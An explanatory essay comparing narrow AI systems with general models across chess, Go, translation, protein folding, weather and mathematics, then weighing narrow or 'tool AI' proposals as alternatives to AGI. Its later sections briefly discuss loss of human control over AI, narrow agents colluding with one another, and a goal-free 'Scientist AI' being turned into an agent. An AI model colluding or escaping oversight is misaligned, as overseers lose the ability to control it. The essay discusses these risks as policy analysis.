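AlphaZero could learn chess by playing millions of games against itself because the rules settle the result of every game. A translation system can't practise this way, since no program can reliably tell a good translation from a bad one. The contrast suggests an explanation for the whole record: narrow systems win where a simulator or verifier provides unlimited feedback that is easy to get, and general models win where neither exists and they have to learn from a huge amount of human text instead.

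A simulator reproduces a task's rules or environment so that a system can practise, while a verifier checks whether an answer is right. The rules of chess provide both, but a sudoku needs only a verifier, which checks the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid.

### Who has argued for this

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton come closest to stating the hypothesis in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They describe a period in which reinforcement learning mastered tasks that researchers could represent "in a simulator with a clear reward signal", including chess, Go, backgammon, poker, Atari games and data center cooling. The same methods did not carry over to open-ended problems, where success has many vague criteria. Training on human text gave models a far wider range of abilities, but in their view the models lost the ability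 to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton were describing periods of research, and they did not test the idea case by case.

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Checking a solution can take far more or far less work than finding one. Engineers need years to write a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A new diet, by contrast, takes a minute to invent and years to test. He argues that a task suits training best if people agree on what a good solution is, and if a program can check solutions in seconds, check many at once, measure their quality closely, and rank them as well as accept or reject them.

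Being able to rank solutions, as well as check them, matters a great deal. A computer can instantly check a proposed factor of a 600-digit number by dividing, but a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was, so a system that learns from its guesses would learn almost nothing.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains hardly any such tasks, so we can't use it to judge whether AI does worse on them. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This claim is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task was impossible. His law concerns AI in general, and he draws no conclusion about narrow systems.

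In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy describes the same idea in terms of practice. A system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Otherwise, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from other training. He expects slower progress on tasks that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense, a description that also fits the original AI-complete list.

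Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, set a looser condition in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. He said a problem suits AI if it has an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. On this view, a large enough dataset can replace practice in a simulator.

### The six cases compared

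| Task | Simulator | Verifier | Labelled data | First winner | Present leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, the rules | Yes, the result | 700,000 grandmaster games | Narrow: Deep Blue, 1997 | Narrow |
| Go | Yes, the rules | Yes, the result | 30 million positions from human games | Narrow: AlphaGo, 2016 | Narrow |
| *Jeopardy!* | No | Only for clues with known answers | Large archive of old clues | Narrow: Watson, 2011 | General |
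| Translation | No | No, only rough metrics | Millions of sentence pairs | General, on whole documents | General, or specialists made from general models |
| Common sense (Winograd schemas) | No | Only for schemas with known answers | 273 schemas, later WinoGrande's 44,000 or so similar problems | RoBERTa, 2019: narrow ability, broad pretraining | General, on newer tests |
| Mathematical proof | In part: Lean applies each step | Yes, for formal proofs | Relatively few formal proofs | Narrow: EQP, 1996; AlphaProof, 2024 | General |

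Chess, Go, translation and the Winograd schemas fit the hypothesis, but people proposed it after they knew most of the results, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Chess fits for an unexpected reason, which is that Deep Blue used the rules during the game to work out where its moves would lead. It hardly learned from feedback, because its engineers set most of its values by hand.

Watson is an exception, a narrow system that won without a simulator. Its engineers could not generate new clues with reliable answers, but they had thousands of old ones. Wei treats an answer key as verification done in advance, which lets a program grade any number of attempts. The archive was limited, but a system needs less feedback when people build more into it, and Watson did not need to learn much beyond how much weight to give each of its scoring programs.

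Narrow systems did not keep their lead in translation, despite a large archive of translated sentences. Checking a translation is harder than checking an answer such as "Nixon" against a key, because a translation can differ from the reference and still be good. Programs that estimate translation quality can also be wrong. For example, they ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above systems that human judges preferred. Sentence pairs also don't reliably contain the knowledge Bar-Hillel wrote about, such as the size of a playpen.

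Mathematics is a more serious exception, because the proof checker Lean is close to an ideal verifier. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with the proof checker. In April 2025 they took its olympiad medal as a sign that learning from experience was starting to overtake learning from people. Three months later, two general models beat AlphaProof's olympiad score with proofs in ordinary language. This is consistent with Wei's law, since AI did master a verifiable task, but success was not limited to narrow systems.

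### AlphaFold

For half a century, biologists had wanted to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A computer could in principle simulate the physics of folding, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that such simulations take too much computation for even moderate-sized proteins, and that accurate models of the physics are hard to make. DeepMind therefore had no fast simulator in which to train AlphaFold.

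Protein structure prediction did have data, because laboratories had measured about 170,000 structures over several decades and put them in a public database. It also had a fair test in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that laboratories have recently measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

At the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold's second version had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. To get this error, AlphaFold's developers lined up the predicted and measured chains and calculated

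√((1/n) Σ dᵢ²),

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of a carbon atom in amino acid i. The sum covers the best-matching 95% of the chain. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, who helped to assess the contest, called the result an "astonishing breakthrough".

AlphaFold was a narrow system, and its designers built a lot of knowledge about proteins into it. The network takes a protein's sequence as input, alongside related sequences, mostly from other organisms. *Starting at Go* explains that the related sequences help because evolution tends to change two amino acids together if they touch in the folded protein, even when they are far apart on the chain. *Starting at Go* also describes how researchers turned to such statistics after physics alone fell short.

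The designers also built geometry into the network. It keeps a description of how every pair of amino acids relates, and it updates each pair using their relations to a third amino acid, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A and C can't be far apart. A later part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid object that it can move and turn, using a form of attention that gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. Jumper and colleagues credit these choices with letting the network learn efficiently from limited data, and they found through ablations that several components contributed to its accuracy. But AlphaFold learned to place hydrogen bonds without being given a rule for scoring them.

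To get more from the data, the team then used a trained copy of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from real structures. Accuracy improved considerably, even though no simulator or laboratory had checked the new examples. Evolutionary data remained important, and accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

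AlphaFold contradicts the strict hypothesis because it won without unlimited feedback. It fits the looser condition in the Nobel lecture, but this is unsurprising because the lecture was largely about AlphaFold. Human text was a poor substitute here because biologists record the positions of atoms in databases rather than in prose. Specialist networks are still useful for this work, and OpenAI used two of them to screen the proteins that GPT-6 designed.

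### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have a simulator, but it is slow and imperfect. A forecasting center estimates the current state of the atmosphere, then uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. It repeats the calculation from slightly different starting points to get an ensemble, a range of possible outcomes.

AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They do not practise in a simulator. Forecasters can check yesterday's forecast against today's weather with almost no effort, but they cannot make new days of data arrive faster. Once trained, a model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while the physical simulation needs a supercomputer.

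Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI systems with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a leading physical model. One of their measures was

∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ x)]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, x is the actual temperature, and 1(z ≥ x) equals 1 if z is at least x and 0 otherwise. For a forecast that gives a single temperature with certainty, this is just the size of the error in degrees. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a score 25% lower, and so better, than ECMWF's. Correcting ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical method lowered its score by only 14%.

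Researchers have disagreed about how well AI models forecast extreme weather. A model that learns from past weather might fail when a record falls, whereas the equations of physics still apply. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). Wessel's group replied that the AI models in that study gave only one forecast each and had learned to minimize squared error. Suppose that 36°C and 42°C are equally likely and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C, so such a model won't predict a record even though there is a 50% chance of one.

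When Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, the AI systems did better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction did about as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure, but worse on scores that also penalize false alarms.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles and also found them ahead for almost all heat and cold records. Their lead in wind speed shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. Both studies covered only 2022, and Van Velthoven's group warn that rankings can depend on which dataset counts as the truth. Even so, the earlier result looks like a problem with forecasts of the average more than with AI forecasts in general.

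AI has also done well at forecasting hurricanes. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) describes a comparison through September 6, 2026, in which Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than any other model. Its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. It only matched the official forecasts on intensity, where a method that combines and corrects several models did best.

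A team at the University at Albany tested a Google model on 385 storms from June 2022 to May 2026. The model beat the US government's hurricane models at every forecast range from one to five days but tended to underestimate how strong storms would become, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). Google made its cyclone model freely available in August. The model could give an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

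These systems are all narrow, and none of the comparisons includes a language model. But the systems have depended on the physical simulator, which turns scattered measurements into the complete maps used to train them and to start each forecast. Developers are now reducing this dependence. *WeatherNext 3* also uses satellite images and readings from weather stations, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations.

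### How general models use verifiers

General models now also train on easily obtained feedback, which the hypothesis treats as an advantage of narrow systems. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model receives a question and writes several answers. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with other questions. The verifier might compare the final number with an answer key for a mathematics problem, or run tests on the code for a programming task.

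Earlier chat assistants relied more on human preferences. Developers trained a second network to predict which replies people would like, then used its predictions as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as systems that moved to automatic checks for reasoning. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called training with such checks the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

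The most common version compares each answer with the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the weight it gets in training is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

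If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 57% when p is one in ten, but only 0.08% when p is one in ten thousand. A model therefore has to be somewhat good at a task before a verifier can make it better. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model has had no exposure to a field. Pretraining on human text provides that exposure.

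AlphaZero could learn from scratch because even two copies that move at random will produce some wins and losses to learn from. In mathematics, as Patel argued, a network with random weights would almost never find a correct proof to learn from. This may explain why general models overtook narrow systems in mathematics, even though proofs can be checked perfectly. Olympiad geometry is an exception, because AlphaGeometry's logic engine could generate its own theorems and proofs, and a small network trained only on these was enough for the system to solve olympiad problems.

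So the presence of a verifier no longer separates the two kinds of system, but it hasn't made general models win everywhere. Developers could reward a general model for winning at chess, but specialist engines are still far stronger. Part of the reason is probably that a general model gets far less practice from the same computing power, since it may write pages of reasoning about one move, while an engine evaluates millions of positions in a second.

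Researchers are also trying to extend this training to tasks that have no exact check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses rubrics, which list the qualities a good answer should have. A rubric is a weaker check than a proof assistant, because an answer can meet its criteria and still be bad. Silver and Sutton object more fundamentally to rewards based on human judgement, because a system will never learn a good strategy that its raters underestimate. They would rather reward measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the heart rate of someone on a fitness plan. But these results arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the system's actions.

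### A version that fits the record

The original hypothesis combines a claim about how skilled a system can become with a claim about what kind of system it will be. The claim about skill holds up fairly well. Systems have surpassed people most where they could check their attempts easily and accurately, as in board games and formal mathematics.

Cheap checking does not determine whether the winner is narrow, however. The record fits better with a hypothesis about what a system can learn from the task itself:

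- A narrow system can win if the task's own data contain what the task requires, and if a beginner's attempts already earn useful feedback. The data can come from a simulator or from records of measured results.
- Broad pretraining has the advantage if the task depends on knowledge that its own data lack, or if a beginner almost never succeeds.

Chess and Go provide everything a narrow system needs. Protein structures and weather records do too, because a network can measure how far off even a bad prediction is and so improve from the start. Translation and common sense depend on knowledge of the world that their labelled examples mostly lack. The rules of mathematics contain everything a system needs in principle, but an untrained system rarely finds a proof to learn from.

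*Jeopardy!* still fits this distinction poorly. The old clues did not contain enough knowledge to answer new ones, so Watson's engineers gave it encyclopedias and spent years writing programs to interpret them, and it won. Human effort can evidently replace broad pretraining for a while, though general models later did the same job without that effort.

This version was drawn from eight cases whose results were already known, and it is hard to apply in advance. In 1997, Go experts did not think a machine could learn the game without something like human intelligence, and they would probably have said that its rules left out what mattered. A system that learned only from translated sentences and matched the best general models on whole documents would count against this version. So would a task with plentiful data and informative feedback on which well-funded narrow systems kept failing until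 a general model succeeded.

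## What the record implies for building narrow superhuman systems

Some people who consider general AI dangerous want companies to build systems that are superhuman at particular tasks instead. One of them is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he told a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is smarter than people and can do virtually any task, is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Whether AGI is unnecessary depends on what narrow systems can do, and people can use the history of tasks once thought to need general intelligence to argue either way.

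### Two arguments from the record

Someone who expects narrow systems to be enough can argue like this:

1. Experts thought that winning at chess or Go would take general intelligence, or something close to it.
2. Narrow systems beat the best human players at both.
3. The benefits people still want from AI, such as new medicines, depend on tasks of the same sort.
4. Narrow systems can therefore deliver those benefits.

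Someone who doubts this can reply:

1. Narrow systems never matched people at open-ended tasks, such as translating whole documents, despite decades of work.
2. General models, or systems fine-tuned from them, did.
3. Open-ended tasks therefore require general models.
4. The benefits people still want depend on open-ended tasks.
5. Narrow systems therefore cannot deliver them.

The case for narrow systems is weakest at its third premise. Deep Blue's victory proved that chess doesn't require general intelligence, but medicine still might. The tasks where narrow systems have won also aren't a representative sample. Engineers like to work on games because the rules settle who has won, and much of what people want from AI has no such rules.

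The victories show that experts are poor judges of which tasks need general intelligence. Go players felt about Go much as a chemist may feel about drug design, sure that a machine would have to understand the world to do it well. The record therefore removes one reason to expect narrow systems to fail, but it gives little reason to expect them to succeed.

In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2023), a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, makes the more careful claim that if people can specify a task precisely, for example with a measure of success that a computer can calculate, they can probably train a machine to do it better than a person. The record mostly supports this, but the condition is hard to meet. Nobody has a formula that reliably measures the quality of a translation, let alone a nurse's care.

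The third step of the case against narrow systems is wrong because a general model's success at a task shows only that generality was enough, and a narrow system might also have succeeded. The inference that generality was necessary is fairly strong for translation, because researchers spent more than sixty years on systems that could only translate. It is much weaker for mathematics, where specialised provers were still improving quickly when general models overtook them.

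The third step also doesn't account for systems like Shy-hunyuan-MT, which began as a language model and became a specialist translator. Someone could still build a narrow system for a task that requires broad training but not broad abilities.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, identifies a "trend towards more generalist, flexible systems" and uses it to argue that AI will become superhuman at a growing number of tasks. Its evidence is that early systems such as Deep Blue did one thing, while newer models can translate, write code and interpret images, often without fine-tuning. However, all its examples of superhuman performance are narrow systems, including AlphaFold and Watson. The paper concedes that general models were mostly well below expert level, though OpenAI's o1 had reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive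 programming questions.

General models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so Shah and colleagues were right to expect the trend to continue. But the trend is in what companies build, which depends on more than what tasks require. Shah and colleagues point out that developers have already spent heavily on computing equipment and staff for the current approach, and would lose much of that investment by switching. Their "current approach" is broad enough to include AlphaGo, a narrow system, but a company with a large general model has a similar reason to keep improving it. If few people are trying to build a narrow system for a task, the lack of one is only weak evidence that it can't be built.

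### Which benefits resemble which cases

Both arguments depend on which tasks the desired benefits involve. In the cases so far, narrow systems did well when the task's own data contained what the task required and even a beginner's attempts received useful feedback. Most of the benefits people want involve some tasks that meet both conditions and some that don't.

| Benefit | Tasks that resemble Go, protein structures or weather | Tasks that resemble translation or common sense |
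|---|---|---|
| Drug design | Designing a molecule that binds to a given target | Choosing the target; making sense of an unexpected trial result |
| Forecasting | Weather, electricity demand | Elections, wars, new technologies |
| Engineering | Improving a wing or a circuit that a simulator can test | Working out what the client needs |
| Care | Finding tumors in scans | Talking with a frightened patient; helping someone dress at home |
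| Administration | Scheduling; sorting standard forms | Answering a letter that fits no category |

These are judgements, and the Go experts' mistake is a reason not to hold them too firmly. Drug design is the closest to the existing narrow successes, but a medicine has to be safe and help patients as well as bind to its target, and there are far fewer clinical trials to learn from than protein structures. People forecasting presidential elections get a new result every four years, rather than every day as weather forecasters do, and they need to know about much besides past elections.

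Care at home seems harder for a narrow system, since every home is different. Robot experiments by Korniak's team suggest that practising many tasks helps robots handle unfamiliar scenes. Administration is mostly reading and writing, which general models already do well.

A narrow system speeds up only part of a project. If it makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole project becomes

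1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Suppose a new drug takes ten years: two to design the molecule, two for other research and planning, and six for trials. A narrow system that designed the molecule instantly would cut the total to eight years, a speed-up of 1.25. A general AI that also did the other research and planning instantly would cut it to six, because the trials would still take as long. In this invented example, a narrow system provides half of the time saving that a general one could.

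People would still have to do the rest of the work, and Aguirre is content with that. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he says physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist because we already have nuclear physicists and can give them better tools. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because new treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society.

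He adds that if some benefits turn out to require AGI, humanity can wait until it knows how to build it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy them. That is too optimistic about people who are already old or seriously ill, many of whom would die during a long wait. His argument therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which we can't learn from the history of AI-complete tasks.

### How narrow the proposed alternatives are

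The best-known alternatives to AGI include general systems as well as narrow ones. The Future of Life Institute describes "Tool AI" as offering the specific benefits of advanced AI without the catastrophic risks, and Tegmark defines it as AI that people can control. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high capability, generality and autonomy, and a tool lacks at least one of these. AlphaGo is very capable but narrow, a small language model is general but not very capable, and a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. He considers systems like these the least worrying. Systems with two of the properties, such as a capable general model that only answers questions, are more useful but riskier, and he would allow them with careful management.

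Even if administration requires a general model, Tool AI could include one, so the case against narrow systems doesn't refute Aguirre's proposal. But a plan that relies more on general tools gets less support from chess and Go and depends more on people keeping those tools under control. Aguirre thought this was probably manageable for systems about as powerful as the most advanced ones of early 2025, but general models have since become much more powerful.

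In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). It would be a large collection of AI systems that each focus on certain tasks, including developing new systems. A self-driving car that can talk to its passengers, for example, would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech. The collection as a whole could do anything AGI could, and Drexler says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. But no single system would need to have every ability or pursue goals of its own, and independently built systems could check each other's work.

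Drexler argued against a single all-purpose agent, but he did not require the component systems to be narrow. He thought a translation system could draw on extensive knowledge of the world and still only translate. The record supports him here, since the best specialist translation systems now start from broadly trained models. It gives less support to his expectation that different services would come from different specialised systems, because a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, as Drexler has since acknowledged.

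He also recognised that his proposal would not prevent AGI. Anyone with access to such powerful services could use them to build it, and he expected that someone would unless others actively stopped them.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, seem at first to favor narrow systems more strongly. They argue that human intelligence is specialized for the tasks that mattered in our evolution, and that we think it is general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They want separate specialist AIs for different jobs, such as one to fold proteins and another to fold laundry.

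However, their goal is an AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns new skills. They also expect this adaptability to depend on generic knowledge learned from unlabelled data, and pretraining on text is one way to acquire it. The result would be a set of specialists that all depend on broad learning.

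This may be a good goal for research, but it doesn't avoid the dangers that concern Tegmark and Aguirre. If a machine can quickly learn to outperform people at anything, someone can teach it the dangerous skills too. Goldfeder and colleagues don't present their proposal as a safety measure.

### Using a general model to make narrow ones

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a route between narrow systems and general agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it had intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. A narrow system has limited intelligence, whereas their alternative, Scientist AI, would keep general intelligence but have no goals, and its only actions would be to estimate probabilities.

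Scientist AI has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that could explain a body of data D. It gives each theory θ a weight that reflects how well it predicts the data and how simple it is:

P(θ|D) ∝ P(D|θ) · 2^(−L(θ)),

where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight. The other part, an inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

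P(Y|X, D) = Σ P(θ|D) · P(Y|X, θ).

There are far too many theories to add up exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

The system could also suggest experiments for people to carry out, preferring those that would best distinguish between the leading theories. For example, testing whether a compound dissolves in water could help to choose between two theories only if they predict different results.

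Bengio and colleagues use Go to explain the value of artificial examples. The rules fit on a page, but games generated from them were enough to train a superhuman player. In a field without such rules, a learned theory might take their place and act as something like a simulator. If this worked, it would greatly extend what narrow systems could learn to do.

A system trained on a slightly wrong theory may find solutions that work only in that theory. Averaging over many theories should reduce this risk. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have done less well when the system must learn how the world works than when programmers supply the rules. To their knowledge, nobody has tried the inference methods they need at the scale of today's leading models.

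They think existing kinds of narrow systems may be enough for much of science, at least for now, because most research stays within one field. For problems that need a broader approach, they suggest using Scientist AI to train narrow systems through distillation or artificial examples. These systems would share some of its ability to handle new cases, but their knowledge would be limited to the relevant field.

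This plan requires general AI. Bengio and colleagues say Scientist AI would have general intelligence but would be safe because it lacks goals and has few ways to act. They want it to replace general agents. Someone would have to build the general system before it could teach anything, and then guard it. They admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers, or could use it to design weapons. They propose having another copy of the system screen the questions and answers, and say that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

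The plan still has an advantage over releasing a general model to everyone, because only a few people could have access to the teacher while many used its students. It would also address part of the case against narrow systems, since a task might require a broadly trained teacher but not a student with broad abilities.

How narrow the student could be depends on the task. A student that predicts how molecules bind might need to know only chemistry and biology. One that handles an office's correspondence might need to know about almost anything people write letters about, which would make it nearly as general as its teacher. Narrowness also wouldn't remove every danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents could collude with one another.

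### The cost of one specialist per task

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources favor specialists. If developers spread a fixed amount of computing over more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem (no single learning method is best for every possible problem) and negative transfer (training on one task makes a model worse at another).

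These points rule out a machine that is best at every possible task, but people care about only a small subset of those tasks, which often have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Protein folding and laundry folding are a convenient pair for their argument because they have so little in common.

To see how much shared knowledge matters, suppose each task requires *a* units of training on material common to all the tasks and *b* units on material specific to it. Building *n* separate specialists then takes *n*(*a* + *b*) units, while one general model takes *a* + *nb*. With *a* = 90, *b* = 10 and ten tasks, the specialists take 1,000 units and the general model takes 190. Adding an eleventh task takes 100 units with a new specialist but 10 with the general model. Someone who needs only one task is still better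 off building the specialist, which takes 100 units instead of 190.

The robot experiments followed this pattern. Joint training took fewer resources than separate training for 16 tasks, but more for a single task. If tasks have nothing in common, a is zero and the general model loses its advantage. This simple calculation also leaves out negative transfer, which would increase the resources the general model needs.

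Critics of Drexler's proposal objected to the cost of developing so many systems. He replied that AI would increasingly automate the development. General models have started to write specialist programs, although the ones they wrote for *StarCraft* in an hour rarely beat the best programs written by people. But if specialist programs become affordable because general models build them, they depend on the kind of system they were supposed to make unnecessary.

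Once anyone can rent a general model, a company deciding whether to build a specialist can compare it with the price of renting a general model rather than the cost of training one. If the specialist costs F to develop and saves c per use, it pays for itself after F/c uses. One that costs $2 million to develop and saves one cent per use needs 200 million uses. A junk email filter could easily reach that, but a system that advises on a rare disease never would. So where the two are equally good, specialists make most sense for tasks that people need done very often.

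Accuracy can matter more than the cost per use. A weather service would pay for a more accurate forecast of a hurricane's path even if a general model could produce a less accurate one for free.

General models are also becoming more expensive to develop. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training leading systems grew by a factor of 2.4 each year from 2016 to 2024, or about 1,100 times in eight years. They recognise that rising costs give investors a reason to look for cheaper approaches, but expect most investment to stay with the current one. A company with very many customers can keep the cost per customer low even when training is enormously expensive.

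### When general models catch up

As general models have improved, specialist systems have fared differently in different fields. Specialised provers led in olympiad mathematics for only about a year. Translation companies have rebuilt their specialist systems on top of general models. In protein design, general models have taken over some of the work but still use specialist networks to screen the results. Chess engines and weather models have kept their lead.

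A company that builds a narrow system for a language task therefore risks having it become obsolete before it pays for itself. Investors who expect this will not fund the system, even if it would have worked. So if people fail to produce narrow systems in the future, that will be weaker evidence that such systems are impossible than the long history of machine translation was.

Goldfeder and colleagues compare AI development to natural selection, in which competition eliminates systems that cost too much or perform poorly in the areas that matter. They expect this competition to favor specialists. But it favors whatever gives customers the best results for their money, and in most language tasks that has been a general model. People who want narrow systems to replace general AI can't count on the market to do it.

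Aguirre wants limits on the computing power used for AI, and expects companies would respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. Under such limits, a narrow system would be worth building if it improved on what people and the permitted tools could already do, even if an unrestricted general model would have been better. AlphaProof, for example, would be valuable to mathematicians if there were no general models to outperform it. But its developers used a general model, Gemini, to translate the problems it trained on, so the limits would have to allow general models capable of such work.
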